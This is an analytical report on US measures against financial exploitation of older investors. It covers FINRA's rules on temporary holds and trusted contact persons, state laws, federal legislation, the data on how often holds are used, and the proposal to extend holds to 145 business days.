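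Carlin and colleagues respond that the federal duty to report did not change, and that publicity about elder abuse should have increased reporting. They also found no drop in reports about insider trading or terrorist financing, so firms had not become less diligent in general. These are good arguments, but firms can change how they file even when their legal duty stays the same.

Crime records are better evidence because they don't depend on firms' reports to the Treasury. The economists took financial crimes with a monetary loss from an FBI database of local police reports, and compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. This removes any change that affected both age groups equally, such as more police departments joining the database. Crimes against the older group fell by about 4 percent of the average in the first year after a state adopted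 the law and 7 percent in the second.

Neither figure is statistically significant. The decline becomes significant in the third year, when fewer states contribute to the estimate. The median loss was only about $700, far less than a typical wire from a brokerage account, although the decline was larger for crimes above that amount. The police data make it more likely that exploitation really fell, but they support a smaller effect than the Treasury reports do.

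#### What the study implies for brokerage holds

Standalone securities firms filed only 1.5 percent of the Treasury reports. Banks and other depository institutions filed 72 percent, including reports from banking groups that own large brokerage firms. The drop was greater in counties with more investment advisers per person, but the number of brokers made no statistically significant difference after accounting for advisers.

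The drop was also not significantly smaller in states that adopted their laws after FINRA's rules took effect in February 2018, even though brokerage firms there already had similar powers. The economists suggest that brokers are less effective at spotting exploitation because they know their customers less well. Brokerage firms may instead have made little use of Rule 2165 until a state law protected them from lawsuits. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study's method also can't measure the effect of Rule 2165 itself, because the rule took effect in every state on the same day.

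The state laws combine several measures, so it is also hard to know which of them worked. The economists describe the laws as permissive and conclude that giving professionals permission to act was enough. But their own comparison with FINRA's rules shows that under the model act, delays are optional and reporting is mandatory. The duty to report might explain some of the effect in states that kept it. The head of Alabama's securities division told the economists that firms resolve nine out of ten cases by calling a trusted contact and use holds as a last resort. If that is typical, holds may account for only a small part of any reduction, beyond their value as a deterrent.

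Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory actions against advisers after the laws took effect, and Rice Business reports no increase in customer complaints. This is some evidence against widespread abuse of the new powers. It is weak evidence that honest mistakes are rare, because the study did not count false alarms, and a customer who misses a house closing over a mistaken hold may never file a complaint.

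### Federal law on reports and mutual funds

Congress has so far protected reports of suspected exploitation but not holds. The Senior Safe Act, which became law on May 24, 2018, gives banks, credit unions, insurers, broker-dealers and investment advisers immunity for disclosing suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or older to the authorities, if they act in good faith and with reasonable care and have trained their employees. The law doesn't require anyone to report, and it leaves stricter state laws in place. A brokerage firm in a state without a hold law can therefore report Dean's case to APS with little risk of a lawsuit, but may still be sued for holding the wire.

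The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, a bill, would extend holds to mutual funds. Rule 2165 does not protect the many people who buy fund shares directly from the fund company instead of through a brokerage firm. Federal law generally requires a fund to pay within seven days when an investor redeems shares. In June 2018 the SEC said it would not take enforcement action against funds that delayed payment because they suspected exploitation of an older or impaired investor. The bill would write that permission into law.

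*Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would let a fund delay payment for a redemption by 15 business days. The fund could add 10 more if it still reasonably believes that exploitation is involved, begins an internal review and notifies the investor's contact. A state agency or court could also extend the delay. Funds that use this power would have to ask their direct customers for a contact. The redemption itself would still go through, so an investor may owe tax on the sale even if the request turns out to be fraudulent.

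The House passed the bill 414 to 2 in June 2026. A companion bill was pending before the Senate Banking Committee that July, according to InvestmentNews' *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud*. The House had passed a nearly identical bill 419 to 0 in 2023, but the Senate never took it up. The current bill will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

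## FINRA Rule 4512: the trusted contact person

The head of Alabama's securities division estimates that firms resolve nine out of ten cases by calling a trusted contact. If that is right, the calls matter more than the holds. FINRA's rule on account records, *4512. Customer Account Information*, requires a firm to ask for and keep the name and contact details of an adult whom it may call about the account. The requirement covers customers of any age and exempts only institutional accounts, which include those of banks, insurers and anyone with total assets of at least $50 million.

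### What the firm must ask and disclose

A firm must make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name, but it may open the account without one. FINRA's FAQ says that asking for the name on the account-opening form is enough, even if the customer ignores the question. The firm must ask again when it updates the customer's records, which for many accounts is every three years. For accounts opened before February 2018, firms could wait until the next update to ask, so some long-standing customers probably first saw the question in 2020 or 2021.

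The firm must also tell the customer in writing when it may call the contact. The permitted purposes are:

- to address possible financial exploitation
- to check the customer's current contact details or health
- to find out whether the customer has a guardian, executor, trustee or attorney-in-fact
- to do what Rule 2165 allows, such as giving the two-day notice of a hold

A customer who names someone after reading this disclosure consents to the calls. The SEC considers the calls consistent with federal privacy rules, partly because of that consent and partly because of the need to prevent fraud. The firm can call without suspecting a crime. The examples in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-31* include a customer who has moved without telling the firm and an ill customer who has stopped answering the phone.

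The trusted contact can't place or cancel an order, and the firm may disregard what she tells it. The firm doesn't have to tell her that the customer has named her, so she may first learn of her role from a call about a suspicious wire.

If a customer hasn't named a trusted contact, the firm may still be able to call a relative or another associate of the customer. FINRA notes that some state laws and some firms' customer contracts allow this. But the firm then has to guess whom the customer would have chosen.

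### A call about a romance scam

Suppose that Ruth, a widow of 71, named her daughter Claire as her trusted contact when she opened her account. She later asks the firm to sell a fund she has owned for fifteen years and wire the proceeds, $40,000, to a bank abroad. Her request shows three of the warning signs on a law firm's list that Jason (2026) quotes in *Who Do You Want Watching Out for You?*: a large withdrawal, the sale of a long-held security and a wire to a foreign account.

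The representative talks to Ruth first. She says the money is for Martin, an engineer she met online four months ago, whose equipment is stuck at customs. She won't say whether they have met in person. She is cheerful and confident, and she wants the money sent that day.

The representative consults a compliance officer, who finds nothing to suggest that Claire is involved, so the representative calls her. The representative is allowed to describe the wire and the firm's concern because the call is meant to address possible exploitation. She asks whether Claire knows Martin, whether anyone in the family has met him, and how Ruth has been lately.

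| Claire's answer | What the firm gains |
|---|---|
| Ruth has already sent Martin $15,000 from her bank, and he has canceled two visits | Much stronger grounds for a hold, and a daughter who can go and see Ruth |
| She has met Martin several times and knows his employer | Details it can check, and a reason to send the wire |
| She has never heard of Martin | Very little, since Ruth may have kept a real relationship to herself |
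| She doesn't pick up | Nothing |

The call is therefore only as useful as what Claire knows. She may also be able to persuade her mother to withdraw the order, but only Ruth can do that, and she may well refuse. Claire can't stop the wire herself. Most of the investment fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were being scammed, and Ruth has had four months of affectionate messages. She may trust her daughter more than a compliance officer, or she may decide that Claire is worried about her inheritance.

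If Ruth insists, Rule 2165 lets the firm place a hold because she is over 65, as long as it reasonably believes that Martin is exploiting her. If she were 58 and in good health, the rule wouldn't apply. The firm could still call Claire, but if neither the firm nor Claire could change Ruth's mind, the firm would have to send the money or refuse without the protection of the safe harbor.

The call also intrudes on Ruth's privacy if the suspicion is wrong, because Claire now knows about Martin and the $40,000. The firm can end a hold on a legitimate payment by releasing the money, but it can't undo a disclosure to a relative. This is a good reason for the firm to question Ruth thoroughly before it calls anyone else.

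### How many customers have named a contact

According to the FINRA Foundation's *Investors in the United States* (2025), a report on a national survey, 42 percent of investors said in 2024 that they had authorized a trusted contact for at least one of their investment accounts. The figure was 38 percent in 2021 and 36 percent in 2018. In FINRA's own survey in 2020, firms put the share much lower, at 25 percent or less.

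Part of the gap probably comes from how each survey counts. An investor with accounts at three firms who has named a contact at only one counts as a yes in the FINRA Foundation's survey, even though the other two firms have no contact on file for her. Firms were also still working through their older accounts in 2020.

Some investors may also be confusing a trusted contact with someone else, such as a beneficiary or a relative with a power of attorney. It seems implausible that 36 percent had named a trusted contact by 2018, the year the requirement took effect. The firms' figure is old, but it is probably a better guide to how often a compliance officer would have found a name on file at the time.

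Among investors without a contact in the 2024 survey, 81 percent didn't recall a request to name one, 10 percent did, and the rest weren't sure. Forty-nine percent of them said they would be willing to name one, 28 percent said they would not, and 22 percent didn't know. If everyone who was willing did so, the share of investors with a contact would rise from 42 percent to about 68 percent.

Investors who don't recall being asked for a trusted contact may have seen the question and forgotten it. Most people who had named a contact said they did so while opening an account, when customers face many other questions and can easily skip an optional one. Among investors who often trade through a person at their firm, 70 percent had a contact, compared with 39 percent of those who often trade online. A representative's question is harder to ignore than a box on a screen, but customers who use a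 representative may also be older or wealthier, and the comparison doesn't adjust for either.

Some firms did fail to ask for a trusted contact. FINRA's *Trusted Contact Persons*, a summary of its examination findings, describes firms that asked only their older customers, and firms that left the question out of the letter they send every 36 months to update account records. Others asked for a name without explaining in writing when they might call that person. FINRA doesn't say how many firms did these things, so it's unclear from the findings how much of the 81 percent is due to firms breaking the rule. FINRA repeated the findings in its 2025 and 2026 oversight reports, which suggests that the problem has continued.

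FINRA also lists practices that it says have helped. Some firms set targets for collecting names and publicize each branch's results. Others alert representatives when they open the file of a customer who has no trusted contact. But a branch trying to meet a target might accept any name the customer offers, and a hastily chosen contact could be worse than none.

### Whether trusted contacts help

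The Ontario Securities Commission's *Protecting Aging Investors through Behavioural Insights* (2020) describes an online trial on how to get people to name a trusted contact. In the trial, 908 Canadian investors aged 55 and over each saw one of four forms at random and then said whether they would like to appoint a contact.

The control form imitated forms already in use. The other three added a warning about losses to fraud and a statement that most people support the idea of a trusted contact. One of these three also included a prompt to recall a poor financial decision, and another included a prompt to recall a smart one.

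| Form | Share who would appoint a contact |
|---|---|
| Control | 48.7% |
| Warning and social norm | 60.0% |
| The same, plus recalling a poor decision | 49.1% |
| The same, plus recalling a smart decision | 53.2% |

The best result was an increase of 11 percentage points, which the commission calls a 23 percent increase because it uses the relative figure. The 11-point difference is about one in nine investors, but the commission suggests that nearly one in five might appoint a contact because of the new wording.

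Even that may be too optimistic. With about 225 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 20 points. The two less successful forms contained the same warning and the same sentence about other people, yet neither did significantly better than the control. The three new forms averaged 54 percent, and chance could easily explain their 5-point lead over the control. Either the memory exercise canceled out the benefit of the wording, or the best form's result was partly luck.

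The commission also credits the best form's requirement to choose yes or no, and FINRA lists a similar requirement among its effective practices. This trial didn't test the requirement's effect, because the control form had it too, but it may well work, since customers can't skip the question. Participants also only stated an intention, and some might have hesitated if they had needed to write down a relative's phone number.

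#### The missing evidence on losses

None of this shows that customers with a trusted contact lose less money. In its 2026 proposal, FINRA predicts that more contacts would improve the chances of preventing losses, but it doesn't compare customers who have a contact with those who don't. Long and Mierswa (2026), consultants who have helped financial firms protect older clients for two decades, report that firms find it "especially useful" to call someone the client trusts, but add that this doesn't guarantee protection against fraud.

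The estimate from Alabama has a similar limitation. A firm may count a case as resolved because the daughter talked her mother out of the wire, or because she reassured the firm and it sent the money, even if she was mistaken. Measuring how often the calls prevent losses would require checking what happened to the money afterwards.

The St. John's Securities Arbitration Clinic (2026), which represents investors with small claims, makes a more direct argument. Citing a 2019 FINRA Foundation study, it says that scam targets are less likely to lose money if they consult other people or if a third party intervenes. This supports the idea behind Rule 4512 and fits the FBI's observation that scammers try to isolate their victims. But Ruth has no doubts and hasn't asked Claire for anything. People who already have doubts are more likely to ask a friend for advice, so their caution may explain part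 of the apparent benefit of consulting others.

Comparing the losses of customers with and without a trusted contact would also be misleading, because customers who name one are more likely to deal with a representative, who might have noticed the scam anyway. A firm would do better to randomly assign customers to different forms, as in Ontario, and then track their losses for a year.

Such a trial would need to be very large. In the FINRA Foundation's survey, 6 percent of investors believed that someone had targeted them with an investment scam in the past year, and 55 percent of those lost money, or about 3.3 percent of all investors. Suppose a better form led an extra 11 percent of customers to name a contact, and that having one halved their risk. The share of customers who lost money would then fall from 3.3 to about 3.1 percent. Reliably detecting such a small change would take about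 150,000 customers in each group. The largest brokerage firms have enough customers to do this, but most firms do not.

### When the contact is the exploiter

The customer chooses the contact, and she might choose someone who is stealing from her. FINRA requires only that the contact be a natural person aged 18 or over, and it doesn't expect firms to verify the age. In its FAQ, FINRA says a customer may name a joint account holder, a trustee or someone who holds her power of attorney.

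In the earlier example, Walter's nephew Dean used a power of attorney to order a wire to his own company, and Walter's daughter Anna was the trusted contact. If Walter had named Dean instead, and had been too ill to answer the firm's calls, the firm would have had no independent person to ask about the order.

FINRA's permissive approach has some merit, because some customers trust only one relative and a ban would leave them without a contact. A relative who pays the bills is also likely to know where the customer is and how she is doing, so he is a sensible person to call after a hurricane, though not to ask about withdrawals he made himself. A firm could reduce that risk by asking for a second name whenever the first person already has authority over the account.

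A firm doesn't have to notify the trusted contact of a hold if it reasonably believes that the contact is exploiting the customer, and any earlier call is optional. This protects the customer only if the firm already suspects the contact. If the firm believes a stranger is behind a series of withdrawals, but the trusted contact is the customer's daughter and she is responsible, calling her warns her that the firm is watching.

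A stranger like Martin could also persuade Ruth to replace Claire's name with his own, and the firm would have no duty to call him or find out who he is. A change of contact shortly before a large withdrawal should therefore make a firm more suspicious.

In its response to FINRA's proposal, NASAA (2026) asked that firms be able to confirm they are speaking to the person the customer named before they share any information. It also asked that firms check with customers at least once a year that the contact is still correct, and that FINRA consider encouraging customers to name a backup in case the first contact is unreachable or "compromised." If a firm can't reach the customer or the contact, NASAA suggested that the firm take its concerns to a supervisor or the authorities and record its attempts to reach them.

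Verification would stop a firm from discussing Ruth's savings with whoever answers an old phone number, but not with a dishonest daughter, who can easily prove who she is. Yearly confirmation would catch divorces and deaths sooner than a request every three years, but a customer still under the exploiter's influence would probably confirm the same name. A backup contact seems the most useful of these ideas against exploitation by the first one, because it gives the firm someone else to ask. But two people may then learn about the customer's finances, and they may be on opposite sides of a family quarrel.

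### The "emergency contact" proposal

FINRA has proposed two changes to Rule 4512 to get more customers to name a contact. Firms could use the term "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact person," and customers could name one person for all their accounts at a firm. FINRA (2026) filed these changes with the SEC on August 13, together with its proposals for longer holds and for a temporary delay.

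#### The new label

The argument for the new label is that people misunderstand the old one. Long and Mierswa think "trusted" reminds customers of "trustee," and so of losing control over their money. The St. John's Securities Arbitration Clinic reports that some of its clients were unsure whether their trusted contact held a power of attorney. In the Ontario trial, too, participants who had just read the control form correctly answered an average of only 3.9 out of 6 questions about the contact's role. In its *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), SIFMA also expects the new term to increase the number of contacts.

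NASAA replies that customers may take "emergency contact" to mean only someone to call if they collapse. Ruth might want one person at the hospital and a different person to hear about Martin. If she named a neighbor with only the hospital in mind, the firm could call that neighbor about her wire. NASAA therefore wants firms to explain clearly that the role concerns financial protection, whatever name they give it.

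FINRA would require firms' procedures and training materials to treat the two terms as equivalent, and firms would still have to disclose in writing when they may call the trusted contact. But FINRA's examiners have found that some firms omit this disclosure, so their customers might have only the label to rely on.

FINRA's notice cites commenters' opinions in support of the new label, but no test of it. The survey suggests that the old label isn't the main obstacle. Only 10 percent of investors without a contact, or about 5 percent of all investors, recalled being asked to name one. Even if the word "trusted" put off every one of them, winning them over with a new label would raise adoption by at most about 5 points. The label could help more if customers who now skip the question noticed a familiar heading. A trial like Ontario's could test this cheaply and also check whether people understand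 that the firm may call about suspected fraud.

#### One contact for every account

FINRA says some customers name a contact on one account and overlook their others. If Ruth had named Claire on her retirement account but ordered the wire from another account, the firm might find no contact listed on the second one. Firms can already ask about several existing accounts in one letter, as long as they identify each account. The proposal would extend this to accounts the customer hasn't opened yet. Customers could still choose a contact for each account separately, and the Financial Services Institute (2026), a trade group, supports that condition.

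NASAA objects to a single authorization that lasts indefinitely. A customer might name her husband in 2027, divorce him in 2030 and open a new account in 2032. Unless the firm asked her again, it would treat her former husband as the contact for the new account. NASAA wants the firm to notify the customer and confirm her choice when it applies an old designation to a new account. This would add one question to a form she is already filling in and keep most of the convenience FINRA wants.

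## How often firms place holds and how long cases last

Nobody publishes a national count of temporary holds. FINRA makes firms keep a record of each hold but doesn't routinely collect the records. The available figures come from state securities regulators, who count the holds that firms report to them, and from a 2020 FINRA survey. Both suggest that most firms rarely place holds. Neither shows how many holds stopped a theft and how many were false alarms.

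### Delays reported to state regulators

NASAA first published such counts for 2018. That year, firms in states with laws based on its model act sent regulators 426 reports of suspected exploitation and delayed 57 disbursements. The table adds NASAA's figures for the next three years.

| Year | States with such laws that answered | Reports from firms | Investigations opened | Enforcement actions | Delayed disbursements |
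|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not stated | 426 | 81 | 32 | 57 |
| 2019 | 18 of 28 | 709 | 233 | 15 | 92 |
| 2020 | 24 of 32 | 1,102 | 245 | 65 | 139 |
| 2021 | Not stated | 1,428 | 356 | 54 | Not stated |

A report is a firm's suspicion, which may be wrong. A delayed disbursement is a payment that a firm held and told the state securities regulator about. In its release on the 2019 data, NASAA wrote that the reports "resulted in" 92 delayed disbursements, but under the model act the firm itself decides to delay a payment and then notifies the state. NASAA (2021), the full report for the following year, more accurately describes the count as the number of times firms notified regulators of a delay.

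Delays rose in proportion to reports. Firms delayed about 13 disbursements for every 100 reports in each of the three years for which both figures are available. This ratio is consistent with the Alabama regulator's estimate that calls to trusted contacts resolve nine out of ten cases. It doesn't confirm the estimate, because some of the reports that didn't lead to a delay probably concerned money that had already left the account, or customers who had no payment pending.

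The growth in these figures is weaker evidence of a change in firms' behavior than it appears. NASAA announced a 55 percent increase in reports between 2019 and 2020, but six more states answered in 2020. Reports per answering state rose from about 39 to 46, or 17 percent, and delays per answering state rose from 5.1 to 5.8. For 2021, NASAA (2022) put the increase in reports at 35 percent over 2020 and 118 percent over 2019, but its published counts give 30 percent and 101 percent. NASAA may have revised the earlier counts or compared only some of the states, but it didn't explain the difference in the release.

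The number of investigations is also a poor guide to how often firms were right. State regulators investigated between 19 and 33 percent of reports, depending on the year, but they referred some reports to other agencies and sometimes sought help for the customer outside of an investigation. Enforcement actions can come a year or more after the report. None of the figures links a particular delay to its outcome.

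The count of 139 delays for 2020 appears to be the latest available. NASAA's release for 2021 omits delays, and the numbers it publicized for later years cover every kind of case involving an older investor. For 2023, NASAA reported 1,305 investigations and 131 enforcement actions. For 2024, the figures were 3,613 complaints, 1,652 investigations and 53 enforcement actions, according to InvestmentNews' *Digital asset fraud, senior exploitation top NASAA's enforcement priorities*. These figures can't be added to the table because many of the cases would involve unregistered sellers or social media scams in which no brokerage firm had a chance to place a hold.

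Individual states and firms have published little additional data. Reports in Alabama, one of the first states to adopt the model act, rose by 225 percent between fiscal 2017 and 2018, but the announcement doesn't give the number for either year. No large brokerage firm appears to publish how many holds it places.

#### What the state count leaves out

The count of 139 delays is a minimum. Eight of the 32 states with these laws didn't answer, and large states such as New York and Pennsylvania had no such law. Some states that adopted parts of the act, such as Tennessee, don't require firms to report. The count also excludes holds on purchases and sales. If every state had seen as many delays as the average state that answered, the national total for 2020 would have been about 290.

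Holds would be uncommon even if the true number were ten times higher. Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025, far more than the number of holds, although most of those complaints had nothing to do with a brokerage account. The hold figures are also old. Since 2020, FINRA has extended Rule 2165 to transactions, more states have passed laws, and reported fraud has grown severalfold, so firms may well place many more holds today.

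### FINRA's survey of 2020

The other source is an anonymous survey that FINRA (2020) sent to all its member firms in the first quarter of 2020, two years after Rule 2165 took effect. About 3,500 firms received it and 238 responded. Firms could skip questions, and about 190 answered each main question.

Large firms, which FINRA defines as those with at least 500 registered representatives, were more likely to answer. At least 24 of the 168 large firms (14 percent) answered, compared with about 4 percent of firms with 150 representatives or fewer. Another 61 firms that answered didn't give their size.

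Only 31 firms had placed a hold under Rule 2165. Among the firms that answered, 84 percent of the large ones had done so, compared with 6 percent of the others. FINRA's examiners had seen the same pattern in 2019, when some firms that chose not to use the rule cited the risk of lawsuits or the difficulty of judging whether someone was exploiting a customer. Large firms serve a large share of the public, so the share of customers at firms that use holds is higher than the share of firms that use them.

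FINRA also asked firms about holds on trades, which Rule 2165 didn't yet cover. About a quarter of firms had customer agreements that let them hold a suspicious purchase or sale. Twenty-two firms, around half of those with such agreements, had done so, most of them no more than ten times a year on average. If each of the 22 had held four trades a year, the total would have been 88, close to the 92 delayed disbursements that states counted for 2019, but the states' figures would have included none of those trades.

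When FINRA asked firms whether they would hold trades if Rule 2165 allowed it, half said they expected to.

#### Cases that outlasted the limit

In 2020 a firm could hold a disbursement for up to 25 business days on its own authority. FINRA reported that 53 percent of firms had been unable to resolve a matter in that time. Among those firms, 35 percent said their slow matters took 26 to 50 days on average, and 59 percent said 51 to 100 days.

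FINRA's endnotes show that these percentages are based on a small number of firms, not the whole industry. Only firms that had placed a hold could answer, and 17 of those 31 firms had a matter that ran over. The firm counts in the other rows below are calculated from the percentages.

| FINRA's finding | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| A matter outlasted 25 business days | 17 |
| Slow matters took 26 to 50 days on average | About 6 |
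| Slow matters took 51 to 100 days on average | About 10 |
| Neither range | About 1 |

These figures are also shares of firms, not of cases. Suppose each of the 31 firms had placed ten holds, and 17 of the firms had one hold that outlasted the limit. More than half the firms would then report such a hold, but only 17 of 310 holds, or about 5 percent, would have run over. If every hold at those 17 firms had run over, the firms would have given the same answers, but the share of holds would be 55 percent. The survey results don't show which situation is closer to the truth, and the need for a longer limit depends heavily on that.

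The averages have a similar problem. They cover only matters that lasted more than 25 business days, so they don't show how long a typical hold lasts. If a firm resolved 49 cases in a week each and a 50th in four months, its average would fall in the range of 51 to 100 days.

Firms most often blamed delays on a state agency or court that was still considering the matter. Other common reasons were that the customer hadn't answered the firm's questions or didn't believe anyone was exploiting them. The last reason is ambiguous because many scam victims don't know they are being scammed, and customers who aren't being exploited would give the same answer.

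#### Weaknesses of the survey

The survey was voluntary, which probably made the time limit look more troublesome than it was. Firms with a difficult case had more reason to respond than firms that had never placed a hold. FINRA also designed the survey partly to check feedback it had already received, much of it from firms and trade groups that wanted more time.

The lack of data on false alarms is more serious. FINRA asked firms how long their cases took but published nothing on how the cases ended. A hold that lasted 80 days may have protected a customer's savings or kept her from them for no reason, and both would appear in the survey as matters that needed more time. FINRA didn't survey customers, who could have described the harm.

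The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members are lawyers for investors, nevertheless said in its 2020 comment that the survey results gave "important insights" for improving the rule, though it worried about customers' autonomy. The survey supports the modest conclusions that most large firms that answered had used the rule, that some cases lasted more than five weeks, and that slow agencies were a common reason.

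### What FINRA has published since

When FINRA proposed longer holds in January 2026, it again relied on the 2020 survey for its figures on how long cases last. That survey predates the current limit of 55 business days, so it can't show how often cases now outlast the limit.

FINRA also overstated the survey's results. It wrote that the data suggest "about 28 percent of member firms" face matters that take more than 50 days, but that percentage applies only to firms that had placed a hold, a small minority of those surveyed. FINRA doesn't explain how it reached 28 percent, and multiplying the two percentages it published, 53 and 59, gives 31 percent. About ten firms in the survey reported such matters, while 28 percent of the 1,135 member firms that FINRA counts as having retail customers would be about 320.

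The unit is also uncertain. FINRA's 2020 notice gives the ranges in "days," while the 2026 notice quotes them as "business days." Business days seems more likely, because the lower range starts at 26, just past the old limit. But if some firms answered in calendar days, 51 to 100 days would be roughly 36 to 71 business days, and many of those cases would fit within today's limit.

FINRA lists missed investment opportunities, disrupted payments and customers moving their money elsewhere as possible harms of longer holds. It says it is "unable to gauge their magnitude" and asked the public for data. NASAA (2026) replied that FINRA should publish its evidence for the extension or state plainly what the extension is based on besides comments.

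FINRA could collect much of this evidence without a new survey by asking firms for their files on past holds. A sample of a few hundred files from the largest firms would show how many holds ended by Day 15, 25 or 55. With some follow-up, the sample could also show how many held payments customers later made anyway, a rough indication of false alarms.

Complaints about holds would be another source of information, but FINRA has no separate code for them. SIFMA (2026) wants to exempt them from reporting. It argues that a representative who raises a concern shouldn't end up with a complaint on her public record when someone else decided to place the hold, and that this risk discourages staff from speaking up. This is a fair objection to marking the representative's record, but it doesn't justify withholding the complaints from FINRA, which keeps firms' reports confidential. SIFMA's fallback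 request, to exempt only the representative's record, would solve that problem and preserve one of the few sources of information on mistaken holds. According to its October agenda, FINRA is drafting guidance on complaint reporting, though the agenda doesn't mention holds.

### The proposal for 145 business days

FINRA's August 2026 filing with the SEC would raise the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or nearly seven months. In 2020, the longest extension FINRA considered was 75 business days beyond the 25 then allowed, for a total of 100.

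The extra time would come in three steps of 30 business days. In the earlier example, Walter's firm held a $60,000 wire that his nephew Dean had ordered, and reported the matter to Adult Protective Services (APS). Under the proposal, the rest of the calendar would look like this:

| Day | Calendar time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 11 weeks | The present limit. The firm may extend if its conditions are met, and must give notice |
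| 85 | 17 weeks | A second extension on the same conditions |
| 115 | 23 weeks | A third extension on the same conditions |
| 145 | 29 weeks | The safe harbor ends unless an authority or court extends the hold |

At each step, the firm must have made reasonable efforts to find out from APS what is happening and received no answer, and it must still reasonably believe that Dean is exploiting Walter. An automatic acknowledgment doesn't count as an answer. The firm must keep records of its attempts.

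The firm must also tell Walter and his trusted contact, at the first of these extensions, why it is extending the hold, how long it might last and whom to call with questions. It can do this by phone. NASAA asks why FINRA would require no further notice at Day 85 or Day 115, when the reasons for telling the customer are the same. PIABA wants the notice in writing. Both changes would cost firms very little, and Walter, who is 74, should at least get a written explanation after waiting four months for his money.

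#### The evidence on slow investigations

The main evidence for the extension comes from the national association of APS programs. In a June 2025 letter that FINRA quotes, the association says that financial cases are often the most complex and that there are "many examples" of cases that stay open for more than a year.

This makes it very plausible that some investigations outlast 55 business days, but it doesn't explain why the new limit should be 145. An investigation that takes more than a year would outlast that limit too, and neither FINRA nor the association has published how many cases end between Day 55 and Day 145. FINRA's survey doesn't help either, because at most about one firm gave an average above 100 days.

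The evidence also doesn't match the rule. If an APS caseworker investigating Dean's case needs another three months, she can already get it by asking the firm to keep holding the wire. The new steps apply only when the authority has not answered, so the better argument for them is that agencies are sometimes too busy to reply, as firms have told FINRA.

If the firm hasn't heard from APS, a caseworker may be working on the matter but not have had time to call back. The agency may also not have opened the file yet, or it may have decided not to investigate and never told the firm. A longer hold would help only in the first case, where an investigation is under way. The proposal treats all three cases the same, and the firm could reach Day 145 with no more evidence against Dean than it had on Day 25.

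FINRA's best reply is that the alternative may be worse. On Day 55 the firm would otherwise have to choose between losing its safe harbor and sending $60,000 to a man it has good reason to think is a thief, because a public agency hasn't responded. Walter can recover from a delay more easily than from losing the money. That reply is persuasive when the firm's own evidence is strong. But if the evidence is thin and the agency hasn't responded for several months, the firm should look for more evidence before extending the hold again, which the proposal doesn't require.

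#### Supporters and opponents

The trade groups for large and independent brokerage firms support the new limit. The Financial Services Institute backs it as proposed. SIFMA wants firms to contact the agencies every 45 days instead of every 30, because more frequent calls would burden agencies that are already short of staff. That would mean two checks every 90 days instead of three, giving firms fewer occasions to reconsider whether the hold is still justified. A firm could still review its own file every 30 days without calling the agencies.

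SIFMA also encourages states to consider allowing more time. In a state that kept the model act's limit of 25 business days, a firm that held Walter's wire until Day 145 without a court order would be protected from FINRA for the last 120 business days, but not from a lawsuit by Walter. Cautious firms may therefore not use the extra time, which would limit both the proposal's benefits and its harms.

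PIABA (2026) calls 145 days "way too long." It reports that its members have had cases in which firms froze accounts for more than 55 days without an extension from a regulator or court, and without good reason to suspect fraud. It doesn't say how many cases there were, and its members see only customers unhappy enough to hire a lawyer. The holds it describes would fall outside the safe harbor anyway, so a different limit wouldn't have made them lawful. But they show that some firms exceed the limit, and they are the only public evidence from the customers' side about very long holds.

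PIABA would require a firm to place a hold or take other protective steps whenever it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer, and says its members often represent people whose losses a hold would have prevented. But it objects that customers have almost no way to speed up an investigation, so the wait falls entirely on the people the rule is supposed to protect. PIABA thinks a firm that needs more than 55 business days should have to get an extension from an authority.

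According to NASAA, commenters during the drafting of the model act in 2015 described older people whose medical care was disrupted because they couldn't reach their money. Some split their pills or stopped taking prescribed medicine. Rule 2165 is meant to prevent this by letting ordinary payments through. That protects a customer who pays regular bills from the account, but not one whose held withdrawal was meant to pay for treatment.

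The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, also considers the new limit excessive in many cases. According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026), the association suggests partial holds, limited restrictions on trading or closer monitoring as alternatives. With a partial hold, if Walter said that $8,000 of the $60,000 was for a new boiler, the firm could pay the plumber directly and hold the rest. The objection carries some weight because the association represents firms that would gain the extra power. Partial holds don't help much when the whole payment goes to one suspicious recipient, but over several months most customers will have some need that the firm can check and pay for.

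Congress has been more cautious with mutual funds. The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which InvestmentNews reports has now also passed the Senate unanimously, would let a fund delay a redemption for only 25 business days on its own authority. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a FINRA filing to decide on it, so its decision on the 145-day limit could come as late as spring 2027.

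A reasonable compromise would be to allow the first 30-day extension as proposed, because agencies sometimes fail to reply in time. The other two could require something new, such as fresh evidence of exploitation or a request from any authority, including the police. FINRA could then check the firms' records to see how many cases reach Day 85 before deciding whether to allow more time.

### The price risk of a held sale

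When a firm mistakenly holds a sale, the customer bears the risk that the price will fall in the meantime. FINRA hasn't published an estimate of the potential loss, but a rough one is easy to make.

Volatility measures how widely an investment's returns vary, as a standard deviation over a year. For a broad US stock fund, it is typically about 16 percent over long periods. If daily price changes are independent, some of them cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. With 252 trading days in a year, the figure for a hold of *n* trading days is 16% × √(*n*/252). For 145 days, this gives 16% × 0.76, or about 12 percent.

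| Length of hold | One standard deviation | On a $60,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trading days | 3.2% | $1,900 |
| 25 trading days | 5.0% | $3,000 |
| 55 trading days | 7.5% | $4,500 |
| 145 trading days | 12.1% | $7,300 |

The price will move by less than one standard deviation about two times in three, and will fall by more than that about one time in six. A customer whose $60,000 sale the firm mistakenly held for the full 145 days would have about a one-in-six chance of losing more than $7,000. Under the present limit, the same chance applies to a loss of more than $4,500. The 145-day limit is 2.6 times as long as the present one but increases the price risk by only about 60 percent, because price risk grows with the square root of time.

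A single company's stock is often twice as volatile as a broad fund, which would double every figure in the table. The estimate also assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, but large falls are more common than that in real markets. Still, the price is as likely to rise as to fall, or slightly more likely, since stocks have gained value over the long run. Many customers would therefore gain money from a mistaken hold, but that would hardly reassure someone who was selling because she needed a definite sum for a house or could no longer afford to risk a loss.

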